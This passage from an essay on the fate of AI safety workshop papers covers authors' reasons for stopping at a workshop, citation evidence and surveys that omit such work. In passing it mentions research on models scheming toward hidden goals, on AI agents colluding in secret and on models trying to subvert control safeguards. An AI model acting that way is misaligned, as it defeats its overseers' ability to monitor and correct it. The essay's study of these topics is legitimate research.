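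An easier first step would be to trace the 47 ICLR papers and the rejected papers matched to them. Someone could also ask authors with accepted workshop papers to save the version they submitted and, a month after the meeting, list each change they made because of a comment there. It is important to ask before the next conference announces its decisions, because authors who have just been accepted may remember the workshop more fondly than those who have just been rejected.

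## Why do some safety papers stop at the workshop?

Few authors explain in public why they left a paper at a workshop, but Matthew Jagielski has. He says that some authors submit only to a workshop because the workshop is good enough, and gives AISec, a security workshop, as an example. He says others decide that a conference version isn't worth the time because reviewers keep rejecting the paper, someone else has published the result first, or the authors work in industry.

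One of his own papers stayed at a workshop because, after ChatGPT's release, it needed more experiments to interest a conference, and he and his co-authors decided to leave it as it was. He doesn't suggest that the results were wrong.

Authors in different jobs might decide differently about whether to submit a paper again. As a rough calculation, suppose another submission takes two weeks of work and has a 25 per cent chance of success. It is worthwhile only for authors who value an acceptance at more than eight weeks of their time. A doctoral student about to apply for jobs may well do so. If the paper also needs ten weeks of new experiments, the threshold rises to 48 weeks, unless the experiments improve its chances.

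Three papers from the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop are harder to explain. Their authors do not appear to have publicly given their reasons for stopping at the workshop, so the only evidence is what they did before and afterwards.

### A survey on moral disagreement

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, by Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. In a LessWrong post, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe describe a survey of about 1,000 people in the United States on eight moral questions and seven ways to settle moral disagreements, such as democracy, debate and expert judgement. Respondents then had to imagine that each method had produced the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still approved of every method except asking friends and family.

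Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that developers should align AI systems to a way of settling disagreements rather than to particular moral beliefs. They also note that their survey sample wasn't nationally representative and that people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. They therefore planned a second survey, designed to overturn the first, and promised to publish it as another post.

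The second post went up on 5 October 2022, five days after the workshop submission deadline announced in the ML Safety Newsletter. The workshop paper covers both surveys and reports that support for the methods weakened when the questions were worded unfavourably, for example by saying that people with the opposite moral beliefs would make the decisions. A third survey followed on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 March 2023. It asked another 1,000 people which values they wanted in AI assistants, government advisers and robots, according to the forum post *Aligned with who?*.

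No archival version of the workshop paper has been found. An April 2024 copy of Hobbhahn's CV lists the workshop as the paper's only venue, and *Marius Hobbhahn*, a bibliography site's list of his papers to 2025, omits the paper. That omission is only moderate evidence that no archival version exists, because the list also lacks a 2024 conference paper on AI audits that appears in dblp's *Marius Hobbhahn*.

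The best explanation may be that the forum was the project's main outlet from the start. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe posted their work there before the workshop and kept posting there afterwards. They had also received detailed comments from two colleagues and invited more in a shared document, so they didn't depend on conference reviewers for feedback. But two other explanations fit. The paper is a survey of public opinion with no machine learning experiment, which makes it an odd submission to a main track. And Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in May 2023, when a longer version might have been due.

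### A test of causal understanding

The second paper looks more like one that later work overtook. *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, by Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022), tests whether language models can tell cause from effect in very simple settings. For example, a model might read that a car got dirty and that its owner washed it, then have to say which sentence describes the cause. The researchers also changed the order of the sentences or asked the opposite question, and tried to trick the models with a worked example that followed a different pattern from the question.

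Larger models and models that had seen more worked examples did better. But performance fell when a question's form conflicted with its content, so the models weren't relying on content alone.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the workshop. A year later, CLadder, a test of formal causal reasoning, appeared at NeurIPS 2023, according to the reference list of *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023). CLadder has 10,000 questions. If the workshop paper had been submitted to a main track after that, reviewers would obviously have asked for newer models and a much larger test.

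There was still work to do on the subject. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) points out that CLadder's creators hadn't compared models with people, and makes such a comparison. Hobbhahn and colleagues could have done something similar, but it would have amounted to a new paper.

Hobbhahn and colleagues had also already presented the work to specialists at the safety workshop and at a NeurIPS workshop on causal machine learning, and Hobbhahn and Lieberum had posted a version on the Alignment Forum. Hobbhahn's CV mentions only the causality workshop, so a list of safety workshop papers compiled from CVs would omit this one.

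Both of Hobbhahn's papers are in the sample of 30 posters and provisionally have outcome 4 (arXiv or a forum only). This brings the number of sampled papers known to have stopped there to three.

### A paper that won a prize

The third paper won a best paper award at the workshop. Oxford's Department of Computer Science announced in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* that four of its members had received the award for their work on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI agent makes while pursuing a badly specified goal.

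Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose penalising an agent based on a measure of distance between states of its environment. They prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, so an agent that makes a mess and then cleans it up should not be penalised. They also work out when a slightly misspecified penalty leaves the agent's best course of action unchanged. In experiments in several grid worlds, the penalty prevented side effects while the agent still completed its task.

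The bibliography site's lists for two of the four authors, Charlie Griffin (up to 2024) and Lewis Hammond (up to 2025), include neither an archival nor an arXiv version of the paper. The paper therefore falls provisionally under outcome 5, no version outside the workshop's own records.

Griffin had two papers at ICLR 2024, one on how to specify objectives in reinforcement learning and one on what goes wrong when an agent optimises an imperfect measure. His co-authors, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, had two other posters at the workshop, and both reached archival conferences in 2023. A lack of skill or of interest in formal publication is therefore an unlikely explanation. With several papers in progress, the group may have put its time into the ones it thought more promising. By 2024 Griffin was also writing about AI control, which concerns safeguards that should hold even if a model tries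 to subvert them, and returning to side effects in grid worlds would have taken him away from that work.

Reviewers may also have rejected a longer version. Nothing found so far points to this, but a rejected NeurIPS or ICML submission could easily have stayed private.

### Do main-track reviewers reject the subject?

Alex Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli also tested their idea about side effects in grid worlds, and their paper has no known archival version either. Two papers are too few to show that main-track reviewers dislike the subject, especially when nobody knows whether either was submitted to a main track.

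In *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. If even workshops had avoided the topic, authors in 2022 had some reason to doubt that three randomly assigned main-track reviewers would welcome a paper about catastrophic risk.

Two years later, there was less reason for that doubt. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" appeared at ICLR 2024, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Mindermann, Sören*. The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings include a dataset Hobbhahn co-wrote for testing what language models know about their own situation, and a paper Hammond co-wrote on secret collusion among AI agents. Reviewers may still have rejected many similar papers, so these examples show only that the conferences did not reject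 all of them.

Because ICLR's reviews are public, someone could collect the safety workshop papers that ICLR rejected and record whether reviewers objected to the subject, the experiments or the writing. Until someone does this, the claim that reviewers reject safety papers because of their subject rests mostly on impressions.

### Research outside universities

Many safety papers come out of short training programmes, whose participants often start new jobs soon afterwards. The best available figures come from MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that, of 36 scholars who continued their projects after the main programme, 75 per cent published their results as a paper, forum post or codebase, and 57 per cent of those had work accepted at a conference.

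Taken at face value, that means about 43 per cent of the scholars had a conference acceptance. But MATS doesn't separate main-track acceptances from workshop ones, so the main-track share could be far lower. The percentages may also have different bases. Three quarters of 36 is 27, and no whole number out of 27 rounds to 57 per cent, so MATS may have counted papers for one percentage and scholars for the other, or had answers from only some scholars.

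MATS is also reporting on itself, and a high figure helps it attract funders and applicants. LASR Labs, SPAR and Apart Research, which also help people enter safety research, don't appear to have published figures that separate workshop acceptances from main-conference ones. They could fix this by listing each paper with its venue and track.

Some follow-up papers may never get written because the scholars take jobs. According to the retrospective, 61 per cent of the scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and only 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD. Doctoral students usually need conference papers, but someone with a new job has new projects and an employer who may not care whether earlier work is published at ICML.

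Funders can also give credit for informal work. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes a $30,103 grant for nine months of safety research alongside his doctorate. In support, it cites his good record of publishing safety research as Alignment Forum posts. For at least this grant, he didn't need a conference paper to show his research ability.

Hobbhahn's later record is consistent with weaker pressure to publish formally. The bibliography site lists 16 of his papers from 2023 to 2025, 14 of them only as arXiv versions. Some may have appeared at conferences that the site doesn't list, and the newest had little time to get through review. But the 14 include Apollo Research's best-known work on scheming, in which models pursue hidden goals, and other researchers paid attention to it even without a formal venue.

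Some researchers move to industry because of what they can study there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an academic, Krueger, who says many feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. According to Transformer, some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But the belief alone is enough to draw people away from university jobs, where conference papers count most.

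### The argument over peer review

Safety researchers also disagree about whether formal review is worth the trouble, and some complain that it is slow. Transformer reports that machine learning has largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, and that the time it takes to write papers puts off safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. The paper on private fine-tuning from the TSRML workshop took almost two years to reach the ICML proceedings, and someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years would see that as a large part of the time left.

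This argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers can post an ordinary paper as a preprint before review begins, so readers don't have to wait for the conference's decision. The authors still have to reformat the paper, answer reviewers and perhaps run experiments they consider pointless. Whether that is worth their time depends on how much the paper improves and who will take it more seriously afterwards.

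Specialists may also be easier to find at workshops. Boris the Brave (2025) writes in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* that safety work, like any niche interest in AI, is better found at workshops and side events than in the main conference. He spent a whole day at the mechanistic interpretability workshop, where the main talks covered the field's recent difficulties and possible ways forward. An author who wants to reach specialists has little need for a main-track poster. A main-track reviewer may not know the alignment literature and may ask for an introduction to it instead of finding flaws in the argument.

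A more radical objection is that the wish to publish leads people to choose the wrong problems. *Part 2*, a LessWrong post, quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. On this view, most safety researchers avoid the hard problems and do easy, predictable work that is sure to yield a paper. The post itself is a complaint about how such remarks affect people trying to do research. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the objection applies to workshop papers too, because workshops also reward results that someone can finish by a deadline.

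*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for more peer-reviewed papers because academic publication is how the rest of the world tells knowledge from quackery, and because it pushes researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. Some safety researchers reply that their field is too young for this because it has no agreed framework. The post answers that several competing frameworks would be enough, but that without any the field risks "building castles in the air".

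Reach seems a stronger reason than scrutiny to publish at a conference, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed in 2014. Still, conference reviewers stop some weak papers, and forum posts don't have to pass a similar review. Commenters on a forum may find serious errors, but nobody has to read a post closely, and its author doesn't have to reply to comments.

Jagielski raises a related worry about "flag planting," in which authors post a hasty preprint to claim an idea before they have the evidence for a full paper. Reviewers will press them to finish the work if they later submit it to a conference. But if they only post it on arXiv or a forum, the claim can stand for years without that evidence, and other people may hesitate to do the work properly because someone seems to have done it already.

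### Position paper tracks

Researchers who had an argument instead of an experiment used to have few places to publish, and formal acceptance has become more valuable to them because arXiv now requires a journal or conference to accept position papers first. ICML's position paper track, which began in 2024, has given some of them an outlet. A paper that criticizes alignment research can do very well there. "Position: The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML 2026 and was selected for a talk, according to SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026).

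The track can also accept older work. In 2022 Hobbhahn and others posted an analysis on arXiv of whether AI developers would run out of training data. Dblp lists an ICML 2024 paper with the same main title, with "Position:" added in front, and a new subtitle about the limits of human-generated data. It wasn't a safety workshop paper, but a workshop paper could also be published in the track two years after it was posted on arXiv.

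No similar example has turned up for the NeurIPS track, and neither ICML paper is known to have started at a safety workshop. Argumentative safety papers can now be published at main conferences through these tracks, but it isn't clear how many workshop papers have been. A quick first check would be to search ICML's position papers for the titles of past workshop papers, ignoring the "Position:" prefix.

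Such tracks weren't the only option even in 2024. ICLR published "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which is largely an argument. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, published "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", whose title states its position. TMLR published two long surveys of open problems, one on language model safety and one on technical AI governance, both co-written by Hammond.

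The survey on moral disagreement might have suited ICML's position paper track well. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe had a clear position, that AI should be aligned to ways of settling disagreements, and data from two surveys to support it. But they presented the work in December 2022, more than a year before the first ICML with such a track.

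## Are papers that stay at a workshop read and cited?

Papers that stay at a workshop are probably cited less than papers at leading conferences, though nobody seems to have measured this for safety workshops. The closest evidence comes from a small sample of machine learning papers and a large archive of natural language processing research. This evidence covers only citations, so readership is unknown. Workshop-only papers also tend to be missing from surveys of safety research, because most surveys start from conference proceedings.

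### A lower citation rate in machine learning

The most relevant figures come from a study of reproducibility. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162. Raff also recorded whether each paper had appeared in a book, in a journal, at a conference, at a workshop or as a technical report, a category that includes arXiv papers. If a paper had appeared in several places, Raff counted only the most "complete" version, ranking conferences above workshops and workshops above technical reports. The workshop papers in this sample should therefore be ones that were not also published at a conference or in a journal.

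Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, returned to the same papers and modelled how many citations they received each year for up to ten years. Leaving out some detail, the model is

$$\log \mu = b+\sum_k \beta_k x_k, \qquad \mu_t=\mu\, c^{\max(t-s,\,0)}$$

Here μ is a paper's basic citation rate and b is a constant. Each x is a feature of the paper, such as whether its code is available or whether it appeared at a workshop, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with citations. The rate in year t, μ_t, stays level for s years, then grows or shrinks by a factor of c each year. The values of s and c can differ between groups of papers.

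Yearly counts vary around this rate according to a negative binomial distribution. The simpler Poisson distribution assumes that the variance equals the mean, which is far from true of citations. Raff examined a set of papers from other sciences in which the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. The model also allows for years with no citations.

Because β acts on a logarithm, each feature multiplies the citation rate. If β for workshops were −0.5, for example, a workshop paper would get about 61 per cent as many citations as an otherwise similar paper. Raff found that β was negative for workshops and found no relation between technical reports and the citation rate. Raff plots the estimates but doesn't give the workshop figure in the text, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

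Lack of conference review doesn't seem to explain the difference between workshop papers and technical reports, since neither has passed it. Raff suggests that people may think less of a paper that stays at a workshop. Another possible explanation is that technical reports can be as long and complete as their authors like, whereas many workshop papers are short accounts of early work. There is little sign that the workshop papers were less sound. In the 2019 study, the type of venue had no significant relation to whether Raff could reproduce a paper (p = 0.63), although that test compared all the venue types at once and could have missed a problem confined to workshops.

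The main weakness is how Raff chose the papers. They were on subjects that interested one researcher, and each had to propose a new method, which rules out position papers. A workshop paper that nobody noticed was unlikely to reach Raff's reading list, so the real gap between workshops and conferences could be wider. Journal papers in the sample had a higher citation rate, even though machine learning researchers generally favour conferences. Raff suspects that the selection explains this, and it could have distorted the workshop result too. The sample also ends in 2017, two years before ICLR's first safety workshop.

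### Workshops in natural language processing

*The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019) covered far more papers. In June 2019, the online anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) held 44,896 articles, and Mohammad found citation counts for 33,051 of them on their authors' Google Scholar profiles. To compare types of paper, Mohammad used the 26,949 from 2016 or earlier, so each had had at least two and a half years to collect citations.

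Workshop papers had somewhat higher mean and median citation counts than papers from conferences outside Mohammad's top tier, which consists of five conferences, including ACL's annual meeting. About 47 per cent of workshop papers had ten or more citations, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of papers in journals and top-tier conferences. The share ranged from 30 to 70 per cent across the other conferences that Mohammad charts.

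A few workshop papers are cited very often. Mohammad lists 33 highly cited papers from the 2010s, and two of them come from workshops, one on neural machine translation with 1,673 citations and one on sentiment in tweets with 1,369. Papers like these can raise a workshop's mean citation count far above that of a typical paper, so the median is the better guide.

Workshop-only safety papers would probably have worse results than these. ACL workshops are archival, so their successful papers stay in the workshop proceedings, whereas many of the strongest papers at a NeurIPS safety workshop are later published in a main track or a journal. But compulsory archiving may also attract weaker papers, and we can't tell from Mohammad's data which effect is larger.

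Mohammad's way of collecting citations may also favour workshops. It covered only papers with at least one author who had a Google Scholar profile and three or more papers in the anthology. About 60 per cent of the anthology's authors had just one paper in it, and papers written entirely by such newcomers were left out. Newcomers tend to get fewer citations, so if they write a larger share of workshop papers than of conference papers, the 47 per cent is too high.

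Mohammad's figures also support the idea that length matters. Long papers at ACL's main conference had almost three times the mean citations of short papers there, and two and a half times the median. Both kinds were main conference papers, so the workshop label can't explain the gap. Longer papers may contain more that other people can use.

### How later publication moves citations

Comparisons of workshop-only papers with published ones also depend on how citation indexes handle versions. Google Scholar groups the versions it recognises as one work and gives them a single citation count. Semantic Scholar usually keeps one record for a preprint and its published version. When a workshop paper later appears at ICLR, citations to the workshop version normally count toward the ICLR paper's total.

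Suppose a workshop accepts 100 papers and each gets four citations in its first year. Half of them then appear at a main conference and gain 16 more citations each, while the other half gain one more each. The index will list 20 citations for each conference paper and five for each workshop-only paper. Both groups were cited equally in the first year, but the totals alone could lead someone to think that people had ignored the workshop-only papers from the start.

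Indexes can also fail to merge versions, especially when the title changes, as it did for four of the ten firm matches from the 2022 safety workshop. The old entry then looks like a workshop-only paper with few citations, and the new entry lacks the early citations. Even a paper that keeps its title can have several records. For example, Turner and colleagues note on arXiv that the safety workshop accepted their paper on side effects, and the bibliography site ML Anthology has a separate entry for it with a ready-made reference to the workshop version. Researchers could cite either one, so anyone counting by hand should look for both and count each citation only once.

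It would be fairer to compare the citations that workshop papers later published at a conference received before the conference version came out with those that workshop-only papers received over the same months. This would show whether the later-published papers were already being cited more, but it would not separate the effect of publication from that of selection.

### Citations of the 2022 sample

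Dated citation counts were unavailable for the 30 sampled posters, so we can't compare median citations between papers that were later published and those that stayed at the workshop. The workshop page by Hendrycks and colleagues lists titles, authors and abstracts but no citations, and the search for later versions didn't collect them. Someone could collect the counts in an afternoon by looking up all versions of each paper in one index on the same day.

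A comparison of citation counts would be weak until the search has covered the other 17 papers. Only three of the 30 papers are known so far to have stopped at arXiv or a forum, so their median is just the citation count of the middle paper. Comparing each of those three with each of the ten firmly matched papers gives 30 pairs. In a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, the difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the published paper had more citations in at least 27 of those pairs.

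A comparison of citations would also need to account for the papers' subjects. Raff discusses earlier research that pooled papers from psychology, economics and social science to test whether findings that replicate are cited more. Counts from Google Scholar showed no clear relation, while counts from Semantic Scholar showed a strong one, even though the yearly counts from the two indexes agreed closely. Raff attributes the discrepancy to pooling fields with different citation habits. Pooling papers from a safety workshop poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it mixes alignment papers with papers on image classifiers, a much larger field.

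The number of people who might cite an alignment paper has also grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 safety papers in the main tracks of ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, using a narrow definition that leaves out most robustness work. An alignment paper from 2022 therefore had few possible citers in its first year and many more by its third, so its citation count in 2023 could have made it look like a failure.

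The unpublished preprints that Lin and colleagues studied had a median of one citation. The median for workshop-only papers might be roughly similar, though a few could be cited far more, as some papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were.

Citation counts also leave out many of the people who read safety research on forums. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe posted their survey on moral disagreement to LessWrong, where someone could read it and change their mind without writing a paper that cites it.

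### Missing from surveys of safety research

Papers with few citations are harder to find, and three recent surveys of the field add to the problem by leaving out most or all non-archival workshop papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed work to see which risks safety researchers address. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. Silva studies whether safety research addresses harm to Black people.

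| Survey | Where the papers came from | Papers analysed | Room for non-archival workshop papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | two databases of indexed research, plus papers found through 11 influential ones | 383 | very little |
| Roytburg and Miller | proceedings of 12 conferences, including archival workshops | 6,442 | none |
| Silva | main tracks of ten conferences | 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics | none |

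Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the databases in November 2023, then added candidates by following citations from the 11 influential papers. A workshop-only paper that the databases didn't cover could be included only through this second step, which they describe as a search for "high-impact" arXiv papers, so one with few citations would probably have been left out. They acknowledge that they may have missed important preprints and that they excluded discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

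The omission could affect the review's picture of the field. The review sorted papers into eight types of risk and found the most on noisy or unusual data and the fewest on undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction. If alignment papers stay at workshops or on forums more often than robustness papers do, the review understates how much work there is on undesirable behaviour. Nobody has shown that this difference exists, and the 2022 sample is too small and incomplete to settle the question.

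The problem is clearer in Silva's survey. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva first says that the catastrophic risks that motivate the field are almost absent from its "peer-reviewed output", which is a fair reading of the count. Later, Silva claims that AI safety research as a whole rarely addresses catastrophic harm. Main-track papers can't support that claim, because some of the best-known work on scheming, including Apollo Research's, came out on arXiv. Silva also gave each paper a single main subject, so some work on deception may have been counted under interpretability or another heading.

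Silva's main finding, that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, is more secure, because workshop papers would have to be very different to change it much. Silva lists the omission of workshops, journals and preprints as a limitation and plans to add workshops and journals.

Roytburg and Miller leave out arXiv for sensible reasons: preprints haven't passed peer review, many would be counted twice, and there is no practical way to find all the relevant ones. But because they include only archival workshops, their data can include a paper from an ACL workshop but not a similar one from a NeurIPS workshop, even if both had equally careful reviewers.

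Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. Because so few papers connect the fields, even a modest number missing from the data could matter. Workshops are a likely source of such papers, since some, such as TSRML, set out to connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also removed from their network anyone with only one paper in the data, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors. Someone with one ICML paper and five non-archival workshop papers would have been left out.

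Later publication doesn't guarantee a place in these surveys either. Of the ten papers from the 2022 workshop firmly matched to a later publication, six appeared at NeurIPS, ICLR or AAAI, which are covered by both Silva's survey and Roytburg and Miller's. The other four appeared at CVPR, UAI and TMLR, which neither survey includes.

A survey could include workshop papers without double counting by following Raff's rule of counting each work only at its most complete venue. ICLR workshop papers would be easier to find than NeurIPS ones, since only ICLR requires its workshops to post every accepted paper on OpenReview. If the survey reported workshop papers separately, readers who trust only main-track review could ignore them.
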